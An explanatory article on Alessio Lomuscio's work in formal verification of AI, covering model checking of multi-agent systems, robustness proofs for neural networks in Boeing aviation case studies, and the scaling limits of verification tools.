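# Alessio Lomuscio on formal verification as a route to safe AI

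## Who is Alessio Lomuscio, and what does formal verification prove?

Alessio Lomuscio is Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London and the founder of Safe Intelligence, a company that grew out of his research there. He works on the formal verification of AI systems. Formally verifying a system means proving mathematically that it meets an exactly stated requirement, called the specification, in every case the proof covers. Testing checks only sample cases, and Lomuscio thinks that testing alone leaves too many cases unexamined. Engineers have long used formal verification for hardware and computer networks, but Lomuscio wrote in a talk abstract that appeared in Tommy Flowers Network's *Data Science* (2021) that the approach was still "largely unexplored" for AI. His overall aim, according to his World Economic Forum profile, is to develop formal techniques that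 validate intelligent systems before deployment.

### From the logic of knowledge to neural networks

Lomuscio grew up in Milan and earned a degree in electronic engineering from the Politecnico di Milano in 1995. He then moved to England and finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of Birmingham in 1999. His doctorate was on epistemic logic, which provides a formal language for statements about knowledge, such as "the sender knows that the receiver knows the message", and rules for what follows from them. After posts at King's College London and University College London, he joined Imperial in 2006.

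His early research was purely on logic. From 2002 he turned increasingly to verification, according to *Can autonomous machines be trusted?*, Imperial College London's announcement of his inaugural lecture. Lomuscio's website groups his work since then into dated themes. In the 2000s he worked on model checking, which means automatically checking whether a model of a system satisfies a logical formula in all its possible runs. He applied it to multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs or robots act and interact. Between 2010 and 2017 he extended the work to larger systems, including robot swarms. He began working on neural networks in 2015, and since 2025 he has worked on multimodal and agentic AI, meaning models that handle images and language together and models that control robots.

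In 2018, the Royal Academy of Engineering gave him one of ten Chairs in Emerging Technologies. Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies* puts its value at £1.3 million over ten years. The award was initially for five years, renewable for five more, according to Imperial College London's *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship* (2018). He still held the chair in 2025, so it was evidently renewed. When he received it, he called the verification of machine-learned systems "the question of the decade and next" in AI and computer science. He planned to start with simple networks and move on to large ones.

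Lomuscio launched Safe Intelligence in 2021. He has been a director since 20 July of that year, according to the UK company register (Companies House, *SAFE INTELLIGENCE LIMITED*). On 20 February 2025, the company announced £4.15 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Amadeus Capital Partners. It sells tools that look for fragilities in machine-learning models and then make the models more robust. The tools work on vision models and models of tabular data, such as those banks use in lending decisions. Language models were to follow "at a later stage", according to Amadeus's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025).

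Lomuscio probably ran Safe Intelligence at first and handed over to Steven Willmott by mid-February 2025, though public accounts of his role conflict and none of these sources dates the change. IEEE AESS's *Towards the assurance of AI-based systems via formal verification*, an undated notice for a talk, lists him as "founder and CEO". By 17 February 2025, Imperial College London's *I-X Research Presentations* listed him as "founder and CTO". The funding announcement three days later named Willmott, until then the company's head of product and engineering, as its "newly appointed" chief executive. The learned society AISB (2025) then advertised a seminar by Lomuscio for 21 March with a biography that still listed him as CEO, but that text was most likely old. He was still CTO in 2026, according to the company profile that accompanies Cichra's *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*, a conference talk by a member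 of the company. By then Safe Intelligence also offered Spec27, a product for AI agents that generates tests from a customer's description of the expected behaviour. These tests check an agent against a specification but do not provide a mathematical proof.

Lomuscio gave his inaugural lecture at Imperial in 2013, on whether autonomous machines can be trusted. He wrote in the abstract that self-driving cars and robot babysitters would soon be possible, and asked, "should we trust these machines to do no harm?" He said he would survey the model-checking techniques that he and his collaborators had developed over ten years and "try to suggest an answer". The abstract doesn't include his answer, but Imperial put a video of the lecture online.

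### How a model checker works

The main tool of that period is MCMAS, a free, open-source model checker. Lomuscio and Raimondi presented an early version in *MCMAS* while both worked at University College London. A later *MCMAS* paper (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a later version in full.

For each agent, the user specifies its possible internal states and actions, which actions it may take in each state, and how its state changes once every agent has acted. The environment counts as one more agent. A global state consists of every agent's state at one moment. To find all the reachable global states, MCMAS starts from the permitted initial states and repeatedly adds every state that one more step can lead to, until there are no new ones. The user also supplies the specification as a formula, and MCMAS computes the reachable states in which the formula is true. The system satisfies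 the formula if those states include all the initial states.

Formulas can be about time, what a group of agents can bring about, and what agents know. By definition, an agent knows a fact in a given state if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to the agent, meaning that the agent's internal state is the same.

Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook protocol. A sender wants to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that sometimes loses messages but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives; the receiver stays silent until it has the bit and then keeps acknowledging. One specification is:

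AG((recack ∧ bit0) → K_Sender K_Receiver bit0)

AG means "in every state of every possible run", and K means "knows". The proposition recack is true once the sender has an acknowledgement. So whenever the sender has its acknowledgement and the bit is 0, the sender knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0.

The model is small enough to check by hand. The sender has four internal states (bit 0 or 1, acknowledged or not) and the receiver has three (nothing yet, received 0, received 1). Leaving aside the state of the channel, only six of the twelve combinations are reachable. The formula is true because a sender with bit 0 and an acknowledgement occurs only with a receiver that has received 0, and such a receiver occurs only with a sender whose bit is 0.

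A stronger formula, which requires the bit to be common knowledge, fails. Common knowledge means that both the sender and the receiver know the bit, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Even when the bit is 0 and everything has gone well, the receiver cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived. If the acknowledgement was lost, the sender cannot tell whether the receiver got the bit. And a receiver that has got nothing cannot rule out that the bit is 1. This chain of possibilities ends in a state where "the bit is 0" is false, so the fact is not common knowledge, however many acknowledgements get through. Few people would notice this by watching the protocol run, since every run looks fine.

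Real systems have far more than six states, and the number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The EU-Japan Centre, in a text offering Imperial's toolkit for licensing, says a washing machine has about 100 possible states and an autonomous system as many as 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the universe. MCMAS stores whole sets of states as compressed logical formulas, known as binary decision diagrams, instead of listing states one at a time. In one small example from Lomuscio and colleagues, a tree of 15 nodes shrinks to 5. They write that model checkers using this and other techniques have handled 10^25 states and more.

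Swarms pose a further difficulty because the designer may not know how many robots there will be. For this case, Lomuscio's group built MCMAS-P, a variant that Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* describes as an experimental checker for systems "with an unbounded number of agents". The idea is to prove that a few agents show every relevant behaviour of a larger group. According to the EU-Japan Centre, an analysis of two or three agents can yield guarantees for millions. The Centre also mentions a proof of concept in autonomous submarines and lists the need to tailor the toolkit to each application as a limitation.

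### Why a trained network needs other methods

MCMAS requires someone to write down the rules by which each agent acts, and each agent must have a finite number of states. A trained neural network typically meets neither requirement. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights, often millions of them, that are set by training rather than written as rules. Its inputs are typically real numbers, and even a brightness between 0.4 and 0.5 can take infinitely many values, so the cases can't be checked one by one. When Lomuscio received his chair, Imperial acknowledged that the spread of machine learning "hinders the applicability" of earlier verification results.

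A network is still an exact mathematical function, however, and it is possible to prove things about functions. The usual property to prove is local robustness. Pick an input x, for instance one photograph, and define a region R(x) around it that contains all the changed versions of interest. Such changes are called perturbations: noise, different lighting, a moved camera. The network f is locally robust at x if

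for every x' in R(x), the output f(x') satisfies the specification.

For an image classifier, the specification is normally that the class stays the same. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses a common choice of region, in which every input value may rise or fall by up to a small amount ε, independently of the others.

### A proof about two neurons

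A very small network is enough to show how such a proof goes. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons, each of which applies the function ReLU. ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. The output is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 0.3

Suppose the chosen input is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, and each value can vary by up to 0.1 either way, so x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. The requirement is y > 0. Here y can be read as the correct class's score minus the score of the only other class, so the network gives the right answer as long as y is positive.

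The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value at each step. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU leaves them unchanged because they are positive. The difference of the two neurons then lies between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Adding 0.3 puts y between −0.1 and 0.7. Since that range includes negative numbers, the calculation can't rule out a negative y.

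The range is too wide because the method treats the two neurons as independent. To get −0.1, the first neuron must be at its minimum, which needs x1 = 0.9, while the second is at its maximum, which needs x1 = 1.1. No input does both. Exact reasoning keeps the connection. Both neurons are active throughout the region, so ReLU drops out of the formula:

y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.3 = 2·x2 + 0.3

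With x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, y lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is always positive, which proves the requirement. The region contains infinitely many inputs, and the algebra covers all of them without running the network on any of them. Lomuscio means the same kind of check, on a much larger scale, when he writes in the abstract of his February 2025 talk of establishing whether a model is robust to "infinitely many lighting perturbations".

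Changing the constant at the end of the formula brings out the difference between the two methods.

| Constant | Simple bounds on y | Verdict | Exact range of y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.4, plus 0.5: 0.1 to 0.9 | proved | 0.3 to 0.7 | proved |
| 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 | undecided | 0.1 to 0.5 | proved |
| 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | undecided | −0.1 to 0.3 | false |

A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Both methods are sound. The simple bounds may be too wide, but the true values of y always lie inside them, so a "proved" based on them is reliable. Treating twenty good random samples as a proof would be unsound. With a constant of 0.19, y is zero or negative whenever x2 is −0.095 or lower, which is 2.5% of the region, and twenty random samples would miss that strip about 60% of the time.

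A method is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. The simple bounds are incomplete because they give the same verdict for 0.3, where the requirement is true, and for 0.1, where it is false. Exact reasoning decides both cases and, for 0.1, finds the counterexample x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.1, where y = −0.1. Verification tools generally return one of three results, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for proved, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for inconclusive.

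Completeness is achievable for small networks because each ReLU neuron has only two modes, passing its input on or giving zero. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the network is a linear formula. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applied Marabou, a verification tool, to networks with one layer of ten ReLU neurons and always got a conclusive result. Ten neurons have at most 1,024 combinations of modes. Each further neuron can double that number, so the computation needed for exact proof becomes a problem in large networks.

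The guarantee holds only for inputs inside the region. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.2, the original network gives the wrong answer, y = −0.1, but the proof is still correct because it did not cover x2 = −0.2.

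## Why does he argue that testing is not enough, and what does he want proved?

Lomuscio argues that anyone who deploys a vision network has to know how it will perform in its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system should work. Developers usually try to find out by running the network on a large collection of inputs. Lomuscio objects that testing is "inherently limited in coverage" and, in several domains, expensive. He makes this case in nearly the same words in the abstracts for three talks, for Imperial College London on 17 February 2025, AISB on 21 March and IEEE AESS (undated).

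He says verification gives guarantees for a "dense neighbourhood of selected inputs", meaning it can prove local robustness around each chosen image. Developers can also combine it with training, an approach he calls robust learning, to make networks less sensitive to perturbations. He claims no more than this in the February abstract. In the March abstract he added that such models would be more robust than those produced by present learning and testing, "thereby unlocking the deployment" of critical applications. In the IEEE version he also describes the models as "better understood".

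His earlier talks emphasized other subjects. He named fragility and the difficulty of certifying and explaining AI as the obstacles to deployment in the 2021 abstract of Tommy Flowers Network's *Towards verifying neural systems*, and did not mention testing there. His keynote at the SEFM conference in Berlin a year later surveyed his group's tools, from MCMAS to the neural-network verifiers Venus and VeriNet, according to Imperial College London's *Alessio Lomuscio gives keynote on Neural-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (2022).

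The reporter Silverman gives the most concrete illustration of the 2025 argument in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, Imperial's article on the company's funding. A test shows how an AI autopilot lands in the light of one specific sunset, while the company's platform, Silverman writes, covers "the full suite of illumination changes a sunset could create".

Individual tests can miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of brightness, like the thin strip of inputs in the two-neuron example, but a proof has to cover the whole range. However, a real sunset also changes colours and moves shadows, which a single brightness number doesn't capture.

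### Proofs around selected inputs

The weak point of the argument is that someone has to choose the photographs, and any conclusion about the rest of the operational design domain depends on how representative they are. Lomuscio is careful to promise guarantees only around the selected inputs. Suppose a verifier proves a network robust around all of 50 randomly chosen photographs. At the usual 95% confidence, the failure rate among similar photographs could still be as high as about 6%. The result doesn't cover dissimilar ones, such as snow scenes if all 50 were taken in summer. Each proof establishes more than a single test, but generalizing from the sample to the whole domain is statistical in both cases.

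The point about expense also needs qualifying. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026), which Lomuscio co-wrote, notes that ordinary evaluations process thousands of images in milliseconds, whereas complete verification can take minutes per image. Lomuscio presumably means the cost of obtaining the inputs, for instance by flying an aircraft in every kind of light. Where that is the main cost, learning more from each photograph saves money.

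He also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because his company sells verification and robust training. This is a reason for more caution about the claim that verification will make deployment possible, which is a forecast about what customers and regulators will accept. It doesn't weaken a proof, because others can check it.

### Are more sophisticated models more fragile?

Silverman's article also says that "more sophisticated AI models are more fragile", which would make verification more urgent. The reporter states this without attributing it to anyone, and Lomuscio's abstracts contain no similar claim.

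Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), however, found that networks with more parameters tended to be more robust. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, they examined 18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their tool, GeoRobust, searched for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 20°, a shift of up to 22.4 pixels and a 10% change of scale. ResNet34, with 22 million parameters, still classified 9% of images correctly, and ResNet101, with 45 million, 48.2%. Swin was a clear exception, though not the only one. It has 88 million parameters but classified only 13.2% correctly, compared with 36.8% for a network less than a quarter of its size. GeoRobust's results are weaker than proofs because it estimates from sampled points how fast a network's output can change.

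"Sophisticated" can also refer to something other than size. Brückner and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on small and on larger images, and the version for larger images was much more accurate but also more vulnerable to perturbations. Silverman's claim may hold for some comparisons of that kind, but it is wrong as a general rule.

The GeoRobust results also include a test of robust learning. One of the 18 networks came in two versions, and training one of them on images altered to fool it raised the score only from 24.2% to 27%. Robust learning can still work when the training covers the right perturbations, but someone has to know in advance which ones matter.

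### The Boeing systems

A verifier needs an exact specification, and the papers from Lomuscio's group show how hard it is to write one that resembles the real world. The easiest perturbation to specify is noise of up to ε in each pixel. The next easiest is a change in lighting, which adds the same amount to every pixel for brightness or multiplies every pixel by the same factor for contrast. The group applied both to systems from Boeing.

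Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, studied two of them. One is a classifier that labels what an approaching aircraft sees as a vehicle, a person or something new. They checked it with Venus on 20 images that it had classified correctly:

| Noise ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
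| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The other system helps an aircraft avoid collisions when it lands at an airport without a control tower. Its network takes the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of one other vehicle, and estimates the probability of a collision. If the estimate is above 75%, the aircraft abandons the landing. Venus proved that small perturbations did not change the decision in any of 50 safe situations from Boeing's simulator. In 50 situations that had ended in a collision, it found between two and five failures, depending on the size of the perturbation.

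Those failures may not all be mistakes by the network. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that the larger perturbations produced situations in which the aircraft really could land, for example because the other vehicle was moving more slowly. If so, the error was in the specification, which should have allowed the network to change its answer.

A later paper deals with landing itself. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, analysed a Boeing network that finds 16 known points on a runway, such as its corners and painted markings. A standard geometric algorithm then works out the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The specification for brightness is:

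for every α in the chosen range and every point i from 1 to 16, key_i(f(x0 + α)) = key_i(f(x0))

Here x0 is the original photograph, α is the change in brightness, and key_i is the predicted position of point i. The formula means that none of the 16 points may move at all.

Venus proved this for all 20 photographs tested with α up to 0.00005 either way, and for 16 with α up to 0.05. For noise, its proofs succeeded for all 20 at ε = 0.00000001 and for none at 0.001, where it found eight counterexamples and ran out of time on the other twelve. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the successful noise proofs cover changes far smaller than such an image can record. The counterexamples were more useful in practice because they exposed fragilities that Boeing could fix before deployment.

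The specification is too strict because a one-pixel shift in a single point violates it, even if the estimated position of the aircraft barely changes. It is also too lax, because a network that put all 16 points in the wrong place would satisfy it as long as the points stayed there.

In his 2025 abstracts, Lomuscio lists three use cases with Boeing: centreline distance estimation, object detection and runway detection. The last two probably correspond to the classifier and the key-point network. The abstracts do not name the network he worked on, but one candidate for the centreline case is TaxiNet, a Boeing network described in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees.

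### Moving the camera

Some changes, such as Lomuscio's examples of a new background or a change in an object's three-dimensional pose, have no simple formula in terms of pixels. For these he proposes specifications in a latent space, which is a network's compressed description of an image. Changing one number in that description might turn the object round. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 method of this kind by Harleen Hanspal and Lomuscio as very efficient, but point out that it modifies the network. The method also makes the guarantee depend on a learned description, so if the number that should turn the object also changes its colour, the proof covers a different change from the one the engineer intended.

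Durand and colleagues avoid this for one important case, a camera that moves in front of a flat surface such as a road sign or a runway. Durand and Gariel work at the aircraft company Joby Aviation, and Lomuscio signed the paper for Safe Intelligence. Two views of a flat surface are linked by a matrix called a homography:

H = K (R − t·nᵀ/d) K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t describe how the camera has turned and moved, and n and d give the surface's direction and distance.

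The method finds the value of each pixel in the new view by using the inverse of H to locate the point in the original photograph that the pixel came from. That point usually falls between pixels, so the method blends the values of its neighbours. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel in the middle column takes its value from a point f·tan ψ pixels away, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 500, even a 1° turn causes a shift of nearly nine pixels.

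As ψ grows, a single pixel may go from black to white to grey. The verifier needs straight lines above and below the curve of the pixel's value. The method first fits lines to sampled points. It then uses a limit on how steeply the curve can rise or fall to calculate how far the curve could go past the lines between samples, and moves the lines outwards by that much. Venus takes the resulting limits for all the pixels and tries to prove that the network's answer cannot change.

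Durand and colleagues tried this on networks from an international verification competition, using 100 images from each of the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table gives the share of images on which Venus proved the network robust.

| Camera movement | Digits | Objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
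| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (sideways turn), up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Venus ran out of time on 178 of the traffic-sign checks, so not all of the zeros there are demonstrated failures. Roll and sideways movement only rotate or slant the picture, and developers commonly include such changes in training. Durand and colleagues also observe that even networks trained to withstand deliberate pixel changes could be highly vulnerable to camera movement, which is further evidence that a network robust to one perturbation may not be robust to another.

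They then turned to a network that tells pilots whether the runway is visible, to help them decide whether to continue or abandon an approach. Nobody had trained it for robustness, and Venus could certify only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of up to 10 cm and 1% for rotations of up to 1°. An airliner on approach covers 10 cm in less than two thousandths of a second. In their conference abstract, Durand and colleagues call this the first formal verification of a "vision-based landing system" under three-dimensional perturbations. That name overstates the role of the classifier, which the full paper presents as a low-criticality application.

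Even this specification only approximates a moving camera. When the camera shifts, the formula assumes a flat scene in which nothing hides anything else. A turning camera also brings into view scenery that the original photograph does not contain. The method has to fill that gap, and the result depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how to do so. For turns of up to 2.5° on the object photographs, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images with a black border and 42% when they repeated the pixels at the edge.

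### Checking where the box goes

An object detector labels what it finds and draws a box around it, and small errors in the box are acceptable. The usual measure of the box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 10-by-10 boxes are offset sideways by 2 units, they share 80 units of area and cover 120, so their IoU is about 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Brückner and colleagues count a detector as correct if it gives a single box with the right class, sufficient confidence and an IoU above a set threshold.

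The difficulty is that such a detector computes the corners of the box indirectly. It starts from a fixed template, called an anchor box, and predicts offsets that move and stretch it. Non-linear formulas convert these offsets into a centre, a width and a height, and then into corners, and each conversion loosens the limits on the values.

If the centre lies between 9 and 11 and the width between 4 and 6, the left edge lies between 6 and 9 and the right edge between 11 and 14. A method that treats the two edges as independent has to allow widths from 2 to 8, even though the network can only produce widths from 4 to 6.

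IoUCert keeps the connection between the edges. The conversion is one-to-one, so IoUCert can reverse it and turn the limits on the offsets into joint conditions on the corners. In the example, the two edges must add up to between 18 and 22 and differ by between 4 and 6. Brückner and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest IoU under such conditions occur at one of at most 169 points, and the program checks them all. The resulting limits on IoU were more than 50% tighter than those of an earlier method but took longer to compute, so the two methods performed similarly overall.

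The experiments tested SSD and YOLOv3 detectors on runway images from Google Earth, and a YOLOv2 detector on photographs of everyday objects. Each model was tested on 50 images that it already got right. The table shows for how many of them the model was proved to stay correct under every brightness change up to ε.

| ε | SSD, runways | YOLOv2, everyday objects | YOLOv3, runways, 64×64 pixels | YOLOv3, runways, 128×128 pixels |
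|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 28 | 50 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 47 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 12 |

These perturbations are much larger than those in the Boeing papers, and nearly all the remaining cases ended in a counterexample rather than a timeout. In one counterexample, perturbing a runway image cut the IoU of YOLOv3's box from 0.89 to 0.11. The models are slightly simplified, however. Brückner and colleagues replaced one type of layer in SSD and YOLOv3 to keep verification feasible, and the YOLOv2 model has a reduced core. The method also handles only one object per image. With several objects, a detector has to decide which overlapping boxes to discard, and Brückner and colleagues leave that for future work.

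### What counts as a safe landing

IoUCert compares the prediction with the true box, so it comes closer to checking correctness than a rule that the output must not change. But the true box comes from a labelled image, and there is no formula for what a runway looks like. Martin Leucker of the University of Lübeck raised a general version of this objection in a 2022 IMDEA Software talk, *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. He argued that machine learning is popular precisely because the tasks it handles have no formal specification, and that traditional verification is therefore inappropriate. Local robustness is a partial reply. It takes the right answer for one labelled photograph and applies it to very similar images, without defining a runway. It doesn't cover photographs that are neither labelled nor close to a labelled one.

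Engineers can specify how the whole aircraft should behave instead of defining a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, for an experimental Boeing system that follows a runway's centreline. They required the aircraft to stay close to the line, which is easy to state and measure. They then searched a simulator for conditions that broke this requirement, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway entirely. Retraining removed several of the failures. Because this was testing, it could not rule out others, but it checked a requirement that matters directly to safety. The Boeing proofs by Lomuscio's group give certainty, but about a much narrower requirement.

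Proving the broader requirement would take a mathematical model of the camera, the scenery and the aircraft's motion, as well as the network. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), by another group, attempts this for landing, but with images of 16 by 16 pixels and a controller with two layers of 128 neurons. In 2021, Kouvaros and colleagues acknowledged that verifying whole systems makes the problem of scale worse. They called for richer specifications for perception, and for monitors that detect anomalous behaviour during operation. A proof would also need limits on how far from the centreline, how fast and at what angle an aircraft may touch down, and none of the landing specifications from Lomuscio's group sets them.

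## How large a network can his methods handle?

Lomuscio's company reported in 2025 that it had validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, according to a company profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. The method it used covers only a few geometric changes, such as rotation, and its guarantee depends on certain conditions. Exact proof becomes computationally impractical at far smaller network sizes. What a method can verify depends on the perturbation as well as the network.

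### Every undecided neuron doubles the cases

A ReLU neuron causes no difficulty if its input has the same sign throughout the region, as in the two-neuron example. If some perturbed images make the input positive and others make it negative, the neuron is undecided and a proof has to cover both cases. A network with n undecided neurons has up to 2^n combinations of cases. Fifty undecided neurons give up to about 10^15 combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need 36 years. Larger perturbations leave more neurons undecided, which helps explain why the Boeing proofs succeeded for tiny amounts of noise and failed for larger ones.

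In 2017, Lomuscio and Lalit Maganti turned the problem over to existing optimisation software. Their paper, *An Approach to Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward ReLU Neural Networks*, expresses a network as a set of linear constraints plus one yes-or-no variable for each neuron. For a neuron with input x and output y, such an encoding is:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + M(1 − a), y ≤ M·a

Here a is either 0 or 1, and M is a number larger than any value the neuron can reach. If a = 1, the constraints force y = x, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. The software then searches the region for an input that violates the specification. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

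The software rarely has to try every combination. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If this looser problem has no violation, then no combination has one. Otherwise the software fixes one of the variables at 0, then at 1, and repeats the process for each case. In the worst case it still goes through all 2^n combinations. Venus, the verifier that Lomuscio's group used for Boeing, also relies on a mixed-integer encoding.

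### Better bounds mean fewer cases

Most of the leading verifiers now start with bound propagation and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. A single neuron shows how the two steps work together. Suppose the margin, meaning the correct class's score minus its rival's, is

m = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1

ReLU(x) is never below 0 and −0.5x is never below −0.5, so the simplest bound is m ≥ −0.4, which is too low to prove the network robust. Branch and bound splits the problem at x = 0. For positive x, m is 0.5x + 0.1, and for negative x, it is −0.5x + 0.1. Both are at least 0.1, so the network is robust.

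A better bound makes the split unnecessary. ReLU(x) is never below the line 0.5x, and putting that line into the formula gives m ≥ 0.1. A large part of what α,β-CROWN does is find good lines for thousands of neurons at once. This tool, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won the 2025 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. It still uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

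Seven tools competed in VNN-COMP, none of them from Lomuscio's group. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool that guessed would have needed to be right about 94% of the time to break even. NeuralSAT from George Mason University came second and the French tool PyRAT third. The organisers scheduled the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon.

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The next largest had 68 million parameters but only five input numbers, and the third had 67 million but only two. The benchmark for vision transformers used two networks with at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them to two or three layers because transformers, the type of network behind most current AI systems, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The teams attempted problems on all these networks,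 but their tools didn't necessarily solve all of them. The VGG16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

### Rotated digits

Geometric perturbations add a difficulty. When an image rotates, each pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes, and the verifier must bound that curve before it analyses the network. Earlier methods used a fixed range, or one straight line above the curve and one below. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which Lomuscio co-authored, uses several lines on each side, two in its experiments.

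This method fits the lines to sampled values and then moves them outwards until the limits are sound, as does the later homography method for moving cameras. Venus then has up to 30 minutes per image to complete the proof.

The table gives some of the results for 50 handwritten digits. The six-layer network has 256 neurons in each layer, and the convolutional one has two convolutional layers.

| Network and perturbation | Proved, one line | Proved, two lines | Counterexample, one line | Counterexample, two lines |
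|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer, rotation up to 15° | 0% | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| Six-layer, scaling up to 1.3 times | 0% | 0% | 24% | 78% |
| Convolutional, rotation up to 10° | 20% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| Convolutional, shift | 0% | 32% | 2% | 0% |

Batten and colleagues say in their abstract that the method resolves "up to 32% more" cases. That figure matches the increase in proofs for shifts on the convolutional network, so it means a gain of 32 percentage points in the most favourable case. If counterexamples also count as resolved, the largest gain is 54 points, for scaling on the six-layer network.

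On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, the gain was much smaller. An earlier tool, DeepG, had certified 54.2% of images against a slight rotation combined with a slant. Batten and colleagues certified 66%, but Venus reached 65% with single lines, so nearly all the improvement came from a stronger verifier. The proofs were also slow. With two lines, proofs for the convolutional network took an average of 17 to 28 minutes per digit, although the network is tiny by current standards.

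### H²V

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, describes H²V, a method that treats the margin as a function of the perturbation's parameters instead of tracking neurons. A rotation has one parameter, the angle. Adding a change of scale and a shift in two directions makes four. For any setting of these parameters, a program can transform the image, run the network and calculate the margin. The remaining problem is to establish how low the margin could fall at untested settings.

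Wang and colleagues had already approached the problem this way in 2023. Their tool GeoRobust divides the parameter space into boxes, runs the network at the centre of each box and subdivides the boxes that look most likely to contain a failure. H²V instead uses a Hilbert curve to turn the whole space into a single line.

In two dimensions, the construction first divides a square into four smaller squares and draws a path through all of them. It then divides each small square into four and replaces its part of the path with a smaller copy of the pattern, rotated as needed so the pieces join. With enough repetitions, the path passes arbitrarily close to every point in the square. The same idea works in three or more dimensions. A single number, the distance along the path, then represents a setting of all the parameters.

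The curve has a useful property called Hölder continuity, which *Using Space-Filling Curves and Fractals to Reveal Spatial and Temporal Patterns* (2025) describes in a different context, brain imaging. Two positions s and t on the path correspond to settings that are no further apart than a constant times |s − t|^(1/d), where d is the number of parameters. If the margin also changes at a limited rate when the parameters change, the two limits combine into one:

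|margin at s − margin at t| ≤ H·|s − t|^(1/d)

H measures how steeply the margin can change along the path. Now suppose that two neighbouring samples are δ apart and both have margin v. Every position between them is within δ/2 of one of the samples, so everywhere between them

margin ≥ v − H(δ/2)^(1/d)

The network is robust there if the right-hand side is positive. With v = 0.3, H = 1 and two parameters, this requires √(δ/2) < 0.3, so δ must be below 0.18. With three parameters, a cube root replaces the square root, so δ must be below 0.054. If the path has length 1 and every sample has the same margin, the number of evenly spaced samples is roughly as follows.

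| Parameters d | Gap must be below, v = 0.3 | Samples | Gap must be below, v = 0.1 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 6 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 19 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.0162 | 62 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |

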